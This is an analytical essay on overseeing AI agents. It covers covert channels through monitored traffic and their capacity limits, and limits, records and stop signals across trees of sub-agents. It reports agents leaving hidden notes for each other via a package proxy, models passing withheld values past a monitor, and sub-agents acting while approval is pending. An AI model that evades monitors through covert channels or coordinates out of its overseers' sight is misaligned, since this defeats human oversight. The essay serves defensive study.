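Most companies that use agents can't monitor them as closely as OpenAI and Anthropic can. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning from customers since its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good. Customers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's monitor, and they can't check its criteria or error rate. Similarly, only whoever runs a model can use classifiers that read its internal activity.

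A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can read whatever reasoning the model writes. That advantage may shrink if developers adopt designs that keep more of the reasoning internal, because everyone, including the developer, would have less text to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses one such method, called recurrent depth, which saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language.

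Without the reasoning, an overseer still has the tool calls, the host's records and any decoys. These were enough to catch some of the 2026 behaviour. Anthropic's offline monitor did better on Mythos 5 when it saw only the actions, and OpenAI found that Codex's automatic reviewer of risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Cases like that of the internal research model are harder, because its actions looked like legitimate work. In such cases, the overseer needs information about the target, such as who owns the system the agent is connecting to and whether the agent has permission to use it.

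## Whether permitted traffic can carry hidden messages

An agent may be passing on information even when its every action looks like legitimate work. People who favour a gateway, or a boundary beneath the agent, put most of their effort into making all traffic go through one point. The rival views of oversight first disagree on whether that point then controls all the information that leaves, a separate question that computer scientists have worked on for more than fifty years.

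### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but the program needs some data to do its job and might pass that data to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a customer can at least use wrong answers as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

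Lampson sorted leaks by the route they take. A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill, which has to go to the program's owner and could encode the customer's data in its figures. Restricting the bill's form would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but not to zero. A covert channel, in Lampson's sense, uses something never intended to carry information, such as the load on the computer.

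The usage of "covert channel" has since shifted. Millen writes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that engineers now count storage channels as covert too, and call the misuse of a legitimate output "information hiding". Papers on agents tend to use "covert channel" for all of these.

A covert channel needs a sender that uses it on purpose, whereas a side channel leaks information unintentionally. For example, if an agent takes longer to process a long medical file than a short one, anyone who can time its replies learns something about the patient. Obscuring the timing helps against both kinds of channel. But a deliberate sender may look for another channel when one is blocked, so a defence against covert channels has to cover channels that nobody has used yet.

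Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid a confined program to call any other program, but he dismissed this as impractical. A less strict rule allows the call if the other program is trusted or also confined. OpenAI trusted its package proxy without confining it, and its agents used the proxy as a message board. Even trusted software has to guard against every leak, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find all the channels in even a moderately complex system. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the easier step of limiting how much the covert channels can carry.

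### How engineers search for channels

Millen first learned of covert channels at a meeting about an experimental secure operating system. He had just proved mathematically that its kernel obeyed the data access rules. The designer explained that a program with secret data could signal to a program without clearance by using up the disk quota, which the second program could detect. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Complete mediation therefore doesn't rule them out, even if every access decision is correct.

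*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, sets out the methods for finding covert channels, including the shared resource matrix.

1. List the operations available to programs and the shared resources they touch.
2. Mark whether each operation changes a resource, reveals its state, or both.
3. Add the indirect cases. If an operation reveals one thing, and that thing depends on another, the operation reveals something about both.
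4. Pick out the resources that a program with secrets can change and a program without clearance can observe. Discard those where the two may communicate anyway or where nothing useful could pass.
5. For each one left, work out whether a program could really use it. Some turn out to be unusable.

For a company's agents, such a list might begin as follows.

| Shared resource | Who can change it | Who can observe it | Possible remedy |
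| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package store | Agents that can upload | Agents that can download | A read-only copy for each run |
| Common spending limit | Every agent that spends | Every agent that meets a refusal | A separate limit for each agent |
| Queue for a test machine | Every agent that submits work | Every agent that waits | Fixed time slots |

The method's results depend on how completely the system is described. Gligor reports that analysts working from an operating system's manuals missed about half of the relevant operations that an automated analysis of the source code found for one resource, and a third for another. A company that buys its agents, tools and cloud services from other firms usually has only the manuals. Having the code helps, but the work is still slow. A more thorough method took two programmer-years on Secure Xenix, one operating system of the period.

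### Estimating how much a channel can carry

Once engineers have found a channel, they estimate its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. In the simplest case, they time how long one bit takes to send. If setting and reading the bit takes 21 milliseconds, the channel carries about 48 bits per second (1,000 ÷ 21). Gligor calculates capacities of 47.63 and 0.512 bits per second for two channels on the same computer running Secure Xenix. The second channel is about ninety times slower, mostly because the operations it uses are slow.

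Noise complicates the estimate. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the general formula for channels whose signals don't depend on earlier ones:

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T)

H(X) is the average information in each signal sent, H(X|Y) is what the receiver still doesn't know after receiving it, and E(T) is the average time a signal takes. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose how often to send each signal. For example, a sender that chooses evenly between 0 and 1 puts one bit into each signal. If noise flips 11% of the signals at random, the receiver is left with about half a bit of uncertainty, so half a bit gets through. At one signal every ten seconds, the capacity is 0.05 bits per second.

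A defender can disrupt a hidden channel by adding noise or delay, but either can hurt honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a shared database in which any of 15 users can veto an update. One user could signal to another by vetoing or not vetoing, so the system adds random vetoes to obscure the signal. Without them, the channel carries one bit per attempted update. If each user has a 10% chance of a random veto, capacity falls to about 0.15 bits, but an honest update takes about five attempts on average to go through. At 30%, capacity falls to about 0.005 bits, and an honest update takes about 211 attempts.

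Gligor's guide divides the remedies into eliminating a channel, limiting its capacity and auditing its use. Auditing burdens honest users least, but covert signalling can be hard to detect because it can use the same operations as ordinary work. A sender can also encrypt a message before leaking it, so the record looks like noise. Gligor notes that only a constant stream of zeros or ones can be safely dismissed.

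### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, sets bandwidth thresholds for covert channels in its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It classes a channel's bandwidth as "high" above 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It considers channels under 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, given the drawbacks of reducing them further. It also recommends that systems be able, wherever possible, to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

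A channel that carries 1 bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day, or 10,800 bytes, which is a few pages of plain text. But many encryption keys are only 256 bits long, and such a key would leak in a little over four minutes.

The thresholds also apply to one channel at a time. Suppose a thousand agents each have a channel that carries a tenth of a bit per second, which is slow enough that it needs no audit under the guideline. Together they carry 100 bits per second, the Orange Book's boundary for "high", and could leak the key in under three seconds. This assumes that the channels don't interfere with one another and somebody can collect from all of them. A thousand agents taking turns with one shared resource could send no more than that resource can carry. Gligor notes that the Orange Book doesn't require analysts to add channels together, but recommends that they consider it anyway.

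Gligor also finds no specific policy behind the thresholds and prefers to start from what needs protecting. In one example, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of crops. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably detect it if it ran for longer. Gligor considers this tolerable. In the other example, a system creates 64-bit keys, each used for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-hundredth of the rate the Orange Book usually accepts.

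Capacity can be the wrong measure. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it can deliver a four-bit message without error in 15 units. They propose a "small message criterion" to specify how long a message the system may leak, in what time and how accurately. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained flow would compromise.

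### Why reading every message isn't enough

If a sender could acceptably send any of sixteen messages, its choice of one can carry up to four bits, since 2⁴ = 16. A reviewer can confirm that the chosen message is true, relevant and polite but still miss its hidden meaning, which depends partly on an understanding between sender and receiver that the reviewer doesn't share.

A reviewer can instead look for statistical oddities across many messages. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies a model by the cryptographer Cachin to agents. In this model, a hidden channel is more secure the closer its messages are statistically to innocent ones. If the two distributions were identical, no test could do better than guessing. A sender who imitates innocent behaviour more closely must communicate more slowly, which helps the defender somewhat. But the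 reviewer also needs a good sample of innocent messages, and an agent's normal output changes with every task.

Language models can already pass hidden information through permitted traffic. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that one model could convey a value to another despite instructions to withhold it. The receiver identified the value 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and a monitor approved the messages.

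Inspection is still worth doing because it catches crude attempts. Zander (2010) found that most existing covert channels in network traffic were simple and, in principle, easy to detect or eliminate, while the more complex ones tended to suffer from noise. But a reviewer who finds nothing has ruled out only the methods the inspection could detect.

### Limiting what can get through

In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), Metere makes the best case for handling the problem at a checkpoint. Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent, and aims to measure the remaining capacity and make it too small to be useful. All outgoing text passes through one monitor, which standardises features that could carry hidden data and keeps a budget of suspected hidden bits for each destination. When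 a budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. For the same purpose, *AgenticOS* (2026) uses fixed sending times, fixed message sizes and, for the most sensitive work, fixed templates.

Templates resemble Lampson's answer to the problem of the bill. He proposed that the customer calculate the bill from the owner's published prices, so that the program could not choose the figures. Suppose an agent that reads confidential records may report to the outside only once an hour, at a fixed time, by picking one of eight standard results. Each report carries at most three bits, so a 256-bit key would need 86 reports, or about three and a half days. Replacing the key daily would prevent the reports from leaking all of it while it was still in use. But a four-digit PIN, at just over 13 bits, could leak in five hours, and the first report could reveal whether a merger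 is going ahead.

A coding agent can't work this way, because its output is a program. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones carried an "unreasonable performance penalty". For agents, the legitimate channel may be harder to close. Lampson's example was a short bill, whereas an agent ordinarily produces pages of prose and code that could be written in many acceptable ways.

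Reducing the number of services that agents share removes channels between them without anyone having to read their messages. OpenAI, for example, could have given each agent its own copy of the package store, though this would have required more storage. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) extend the separation to the hardware. Each agent's virtual machine gets a companion machine that handles its files and network traffic, and the host computer can't read what passes between the two. This cut the connection's throughput by 51–70% in their prototype, but they don't claim to eliminate every timing and covert channel.

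Separating an agent's runs also helps. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. If the operator deletes an agent's files and storage after each task, a later agent can't pick up a message left there. A slow leak also becomes harder to continue, because the new agent has no record of how far the last one got. Deleting the storage doesn't stop a message from leaving during the run.

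The most dependable way to limit hidden leaks is to limit what the agent knows. An agent that holds only a placeholder for a key can't leak the key, however much hidden data its traffic could carry. This works for passwords and keys, but not for material the agent has to read, such as a contract it must summarise.

### Where the two sides disagree

Careful supporters of a single checkpoint don't claim that it controls all information. Hempel and colleagues, for example, leave covert channels out of Kairos's guarantees. The better argument for a checkpoint is that it can limit how fast data leaks. At 1 bit per second, a one-gigabyte customer database would take about 250 years to leak, so a checkpoint that forces a thief from an open connection down to that rate has prevented most of the theft.

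People who would put oversight elsewhere reply that many valuable secrets are short, that agents can run by the thousand, and that nobody can list every channel. Agents that want to coordinate may need to send even less than a thief does, since one bit is enough to warn that a monitor is watching. They think the company should control what each agent can read, have each service check how agents use the service's information, and watch each agent's reasoning for signs of a plan, though an agent that can hide a message may also be able to hide its plan.

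The quantity argument seems right for bulk data and wrong for keys. Both sides could accept that, but they would still disagree about how much real agents can get past a working checkpoint. There is little historical evidence to settle this. Millen recalls that when someone at a workshop asked whether any malicious party had tried to use covert channels outside the laboratory, the answer was "Yes," with no further details. The notes that OpenAI's agents first left for one another were in plain text, so they are weak evidence of what the agents would do if they had to hide their messages.

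Metere's tests measured how much information a receiver recovered from fifteen working hidden channels. The monitor reduced this to zero in every case where it could destroy the channel without ruining the message. One image channel kept a small stated capacity. But testing known channels gives only a lower bound on what could leak, because a sender may find another. Counting every acceptable output gives an upper bound, which is enormous for free text.

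To narrow that gap, a company could plant random secrets of several lengths among the data its agents use, leave its normal checkpoint running, and pay an independent team to extract the secrets using any agents it chooses. The team should know how the checkpoint works and have as much time as a real secret would stay useful. The company would count the bits recovered beyond what guessing would give, first with one agent, then with ten and with a thousand. It would also measure the share of ordinary work that the checkpoint delayed or spoiled. A second set of runs, in which nobody asks the agents to leak anything, would show whether they do it unprompted. A limit on capacity would be adequate protection for most business secrets if the team couldn't recover even a 256-bit key in a week, but if it recovered one in an afternoon, the company would have to keep such keys away from its agents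 altogether.

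## Whether limits and records follow when one agent starts another

A company can end up running a thousand agents without anyone having decided to. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the model decides when to start sub-agents and how many to start. Sub-agents can start their own, so Anthropic warns developers that "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents." Supporters of central control want the software that starts these agents to extend limits, records and stop signals to every one of them. Those who favour checks at each service doubt that this software will detect every agent.

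### What a new agent inherits

An agent can start a sub-agent inside its own harness or send a task to an agent that another company runs. It can also cause a later run by setting a schedule or writing a file that triggers one. The table shows which limits and records usually carry over if nobody has arranged anything better.

| | Sub-agent in the same harness | Agent hired through a service | Later run |
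| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Often the parent's credentials, with a separate label in the harness's records | The provider's, unless the buyer's credential travels with the task | That of the account the scheduler or build server uses |
| Permissions | The parent's, sometimes with fewer tools | Whatever the provider allows | Those of that account |
| Log | A separate transcript that the harness can link to the parent | Stays with the provider, while the buyer gets the result | A new log, often with no link to the agent that caused the run |
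| Stop signal | The harness can pass it on | The buyer can only ask the provider to stop | None, unless somebody also removes the trigger |

Sub-agents inherit the most from the session that starts them. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, any checks in a Claude Code user's settings also run before each tool a sub-agent uses. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a similar rule for Codex, where sub-agents inherit the parent session's sandbox policy.

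Sub-agents also inherit lax settings. If a user has switched off permission prompts in the main Claude Code conversation, its sub-agents run without prompts too, even if a developer specified a stricter mode for them. As of June 2026, Codex likewise passed on the user's latest approval choices and ignored the sub-agent's own defaults. A developer therefore can't rely on a sub-agent's restrictions if somebody else runs the parent.

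Other limits don't carry down to sub-agents. A developer can list which kinds of sub-agent the main Claude Code agent may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a sub-agent's own definition. If a project attaches a check to a particular sub-agent, Claude Code runs the sub-agent without that check until the user marks the project's folder as trusted.

Claude Code keeps a complete log but stores each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file. Only the sub-agent's final report goes back to the parent, which may shorten it again, so someone who reads only the main conversation may be reading a summary of a summary. Each sub-agent's messages include an identifier for the call that started it, so a company that collects all the files can work out which agent started which. How a stop signal works depends on the product. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes a system in which a sub-agent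 could shut down another with the same parent, although the intended rule forbade this.

A hired agent runs on somebody else's machines. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says the provider should be able to verify that an AI agent sent the request, which person it acts for, and that the person gave it the necessary permissions. This doesn't give the buyer a log of the hired agent's work or a way to stop it. To control payment, *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each payment against both a single-transaction limit and an overall limit, then issuing a credential that works only once. This caps the buyer's bill but doesn't limit what the hired agent does with its own credentials.

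Later runs are the easiest to lose track of, because the agent that caused them may have finished long before. Claude Code doesn't give sub-agents its wake-up tool, though members of its "agent teams" can schedule jobs. A sub-agent can also have a memory folder that outlasts the session, so what it writes there may influence later runs.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that keeps later runs attached to the original agent. An agent woken by a timer or a message resumes with the same name, permissions and log. Retiring an agent deletes its permissions, so nothing can run under its name again, and also retires every agent below it. This works for runs that L3M itself wakes, but not for code that an agent has sent to somebody else's build server.

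### A spending limit in a tree of 121 agents

Suppose a developer gives an agent a $10 spending limit and lets each agent start three others, to a depth of four. There can then be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. If the limit applies to each agent separately, together they can spend $1,210, when the developer intended a total of $10.

Limiting the depth greatly reduces the number of agents, since two-thirds of them are in the bottom layer and removing it leaves 40. Codex's default in June allowed only one layer below the main agent, which would leave four. Limiting how many agents run at once reduces the total much less, because an agent can start more when others finish. OpenAI warns that its limit of six open threads doesn't remove the cost risk of deeper trees.

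Anthropic's kit can apply a single cost limit to a whole query, including all its sub-agents. It stops the query once the estimated total reaches the limit, though the final cost may be slightly higher. The limit covers the cost of running the models, not money the agents spend on refunds or purchases.

The alternative is to divide the budget whenever an agent starts another. Let B be an agent's budget, c its own spending, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ the budgets it gives its three children. The rule is

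c + B₁ + B₂ + B₃ ≤ B.

An agent with no children spends at most its own budget. Its parent's branch spends at most the parent's own costs plus the children's budgets, and the rule keeps that total within the parent's budget. The same reasoning applies at each layer above, so the whole tree stays within the first agent's $10. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction, even when agents retry failed work.

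The drawback of dividing a budget is that the agents at the bottom get very little. If every agent above the bottom layer keeps a tenth of its budget and splits the rest equally, the first agent keeps $1 of its $10 and each of the 81 at the bottom gets about 8 cents. One agent may run out of money halfway through its task while another leaves its share unspent. L3M returns a child's loan to its parent when the child retires, which helps, although its proof covers only a single batch of loans.

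Writing a budget into each agent's credential doesn't necessarily limit what the agents spend in total. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, the budget in a token applies only to that token. The software that checks the token doesn't add up spending, and the protocol leaves the total to whoever runs the agents. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, keeps a running total by subtracting whatever a sub-agent spends from its parent's budget as well as its own. The subtraction needs testing, because an early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, had a bug that let a split increase the parent's allowance. The next version fixed the bug.

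Correct budget arithmetic can still fail when a message is lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user has authorised two payments.

1. A coordinating agent gives worker A and worker B one payment each.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
4. The software waits, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's payment to the coordinator.
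5. B receives the returned payment and spends it.
6. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments in all.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep A's share reserved until the payment service proves that no payment occurred. A long silence doesn't count as proof, so some money may stay locked indefinitely, which is inconvenient but better than paying a supplier twice. Their guarantee also requires every payment to pass through a gateway that enforces these rules.

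### Passing authority down the tree

Permissions need the same care as money. Suppose Dana, an office manager, asks a planning agent to arrange a conference trip. The planning agent starts a second agent to handle travel, which starts a third to find a hotel.

1. Dana's software turns the request into explicit limits: travel bookings only, up to $2,000, until Friday, with at most two handovers.
2. An authorisation server issues a token that names Dana as the user and the planning agent as the one acting for her.
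3. The planning agent starts the travel agent and asks the server to exchange its token for a narrower one. The new token still names Dana, but now names the travel agent as the actor, with a limit of $1,500 and one handover left.
4. The travel agent does the same for the hotel agent, whose token covers hotels only, up to $600, with no further handovers.
5. The hotel's booking service checks the token, the limit and the chain of agents back to Dana.
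6. If Dana cancels the trip, the server revokes the planning agent's token and everything issued under it. Any service that checks with the server refuses the hotel agent's next request.

Step 1 is harder than it looks because people usually give agents a goal, such as "triage these tickets", and leave the model to work out the actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends an "authorization envelope" that specifies the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time and number of handovers. Somebody still has to translate Dana's goal into such an envelope, and any mistakes in it carry over to every agent down the chain.

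*Bounded Agents* (2026) limits a new agent to actions that both its parent's permissions and its own role allow. For example, a travel agent that could normally hire cars can't do so if the planning agent that started it can't. The surrounding infrastructure works out these limits, so the agents can't influence them. L3M is stricter because it refuses an excessive request outright instead of reducing it to what is allowed.

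The exchange in steps 3 and 4 uses an existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) compares it with Macaroons and Biscuits, token formats that let holders add restrictions without contacting a server. Token exchange is slower but makes revocation simpler, because a central server issues every token. With the other formats, agents can keep delegating while the server is unreachable. But Zhu and Wang observe that two sub-agents can then hold equally narrow tokens for the same remaining payment, and neither token determines which of them may spend it.

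*AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace a request back to the person who started it. Services also describe permissions in different terms, so a program can't reliably tell whether one service's permission is narrower than another's. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it in the chain.

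Revocation can also go too far. Dana's trip and a colleague's may use the same hotel agent, and cancelling one trip shouldn't stop the other. A scheme called VERA, covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cuts a single link in the chain and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid path leads to it. This requires an accurate record of which agent started which.

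Handing a task to another agent can also make the parent safer. Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that sorts bug reports. Anyone can write these reports, so they may contain planted instructions. The agent passes each report to a fresh sub-agent with no project files or network access, and a small program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as the sub-agent's answer. This limits a planted instruction's influence on the parent to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per report. The answer may still be wrong, but the sub-agent has almost no power that a planted instruction could misuse.

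### When a pause stops only one branch

A stop signal may not reach all of the work, even inside one harness. In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, tested six widely used open-source packages for building agents: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first five can pause for a person's approval before an action, but CrewAI asks for feedback only afterwards.

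Khan wrote small test programs with two parallel branches, one waiting for approval and the other with an action to carry out. In all five frameworks with an approval gate, the second branch acted while the approval was still pending, so a person who then clicked "reject" was too late to prevent the action. The programs contained no language model, so the fault was in how the frameworks schedule work. The branches weren't separate agents, but a parent that runs several sub-agents at once could create the same situation.

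In a larger test of 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own branch.

In all six frameworks, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Both versions of LangGraph also restarted an interrupted step from its beginning after approval, which repeated any action the step had already taken.

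Khan then gave four live models three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%, an action took effect while approval was pending. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. The DeepSeek model accounted for none because it never requested the action together with another call. Whenever one of the other three models did, the framework let the action through.

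Results were milder on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 tool-using turns by GPT-4o or Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one step at a time. In 71 turns they requested an action that would need approval, and they never combined it with a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o accounted for 52 of those 71 turns, and in 9 of them it requested several changes at once.

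This caution depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is an old model, so its rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The tests without a model are better evidence, because they show that the frameworks provided no protection whenever a model worked in parallel.

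### SoundGate

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the framework. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it has to ask SoundGate for permission. The request carries an identifier for the run and a key for the particular action. SoundGate then applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that somebody has rejected.
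- It releases each action only once, so a restarted step can't repeat it.
- It refuses anything from a cancelled run, however late the request arrives.

SoundGate holds back effects without freezing agents, so other branches can keep reading and calculating during a pause. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through it, none took effect before a decision. On 20 retail tasks from τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about 1 millisecond to each. If SoundGate is down, tools must not act. This is the right choice for payments, but it means an outage stops every agent that depends on SoundGate.

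The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through SoundGate. *Stop Means Stop* reports that connecting a tool takes about 20 lines of code, but a developer with many tools may forget to connect one, and that tool then acts unchecked. If the operator blocks all other network connections, a forgotten tool fails with an error instead. In a further test, a stricter operating-system profile also blocked file writes, shared memory and local connections between programs.

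SoundGate cancels by run identifier, so one cancellation blocks further effects from a parent and all its sub-agents only if they share an identifier. If the harness gives each sub-agent a new identifier, or a scheduled job starts the next morning under its own, somebody has to keep a record of which runs belong together and cancel them all.

### Controlling the tree or guarding each resource

A central controller can count the agents, divide one budget among them and cancel a whole branch, which no single service can do. But it controls only the agents it tracks. If an agent uses a shell command to launch a second agent program, the harness may record the command without registering a new agent. Hired agents and later runs are even harder to include.

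By contrast, a service can enforce a token's limit whichever agent sends the request, as in the refund example, but it has no record of what the tree has spent elsewhere. Suppose Dana's agents may spend $2,000 in total and can buy from five companies. If each company enforces the $2,000 limit but counts only its own sales, the agents can spend $10,000.

The companies could check a common account before each sale, but somebody would have to run that account, and sales would stop whenever it was unreachable. Zhu and Wang prove that when services can't communicate, they can't all keep drawing on the same unallocated money without risking an overspend. Each company could instead receive $400 in advance and keep selling during an outage, but none could then accept a $500 booking, even if the others had sold nothing.

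Totals and stop signals therefore seem to need central control, while services are better placed to refuse individual requests. The two sides can agree on that and still disagree about which to build first, which depends on how many agents start without the central controller having a record of them. There is little public evidence on that number. A company could estimate it by comparing the agent runs in a month of model provider bills and logs from its important services with the harness's records.

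The company could then build a test tree with sub-agents, hired agents and scheduled runs, give the first agent a fixed budget, and cancel that agent at a random moment. In some trials it should also cut the connections between parts of the tree. The services' records would show how much the tree spent, how many effects occurred after the cancellation, and how many of those were traceable to the user. The company should run the test with central control alone, with checks at the services alone, and with both. If central control alone kept the tree within budget and stopped everything within seconds, the company could reasonably start there. If hired agents or overnight jobs kept acting, it would need the services to check the chain themselves, even if it had a good harness.
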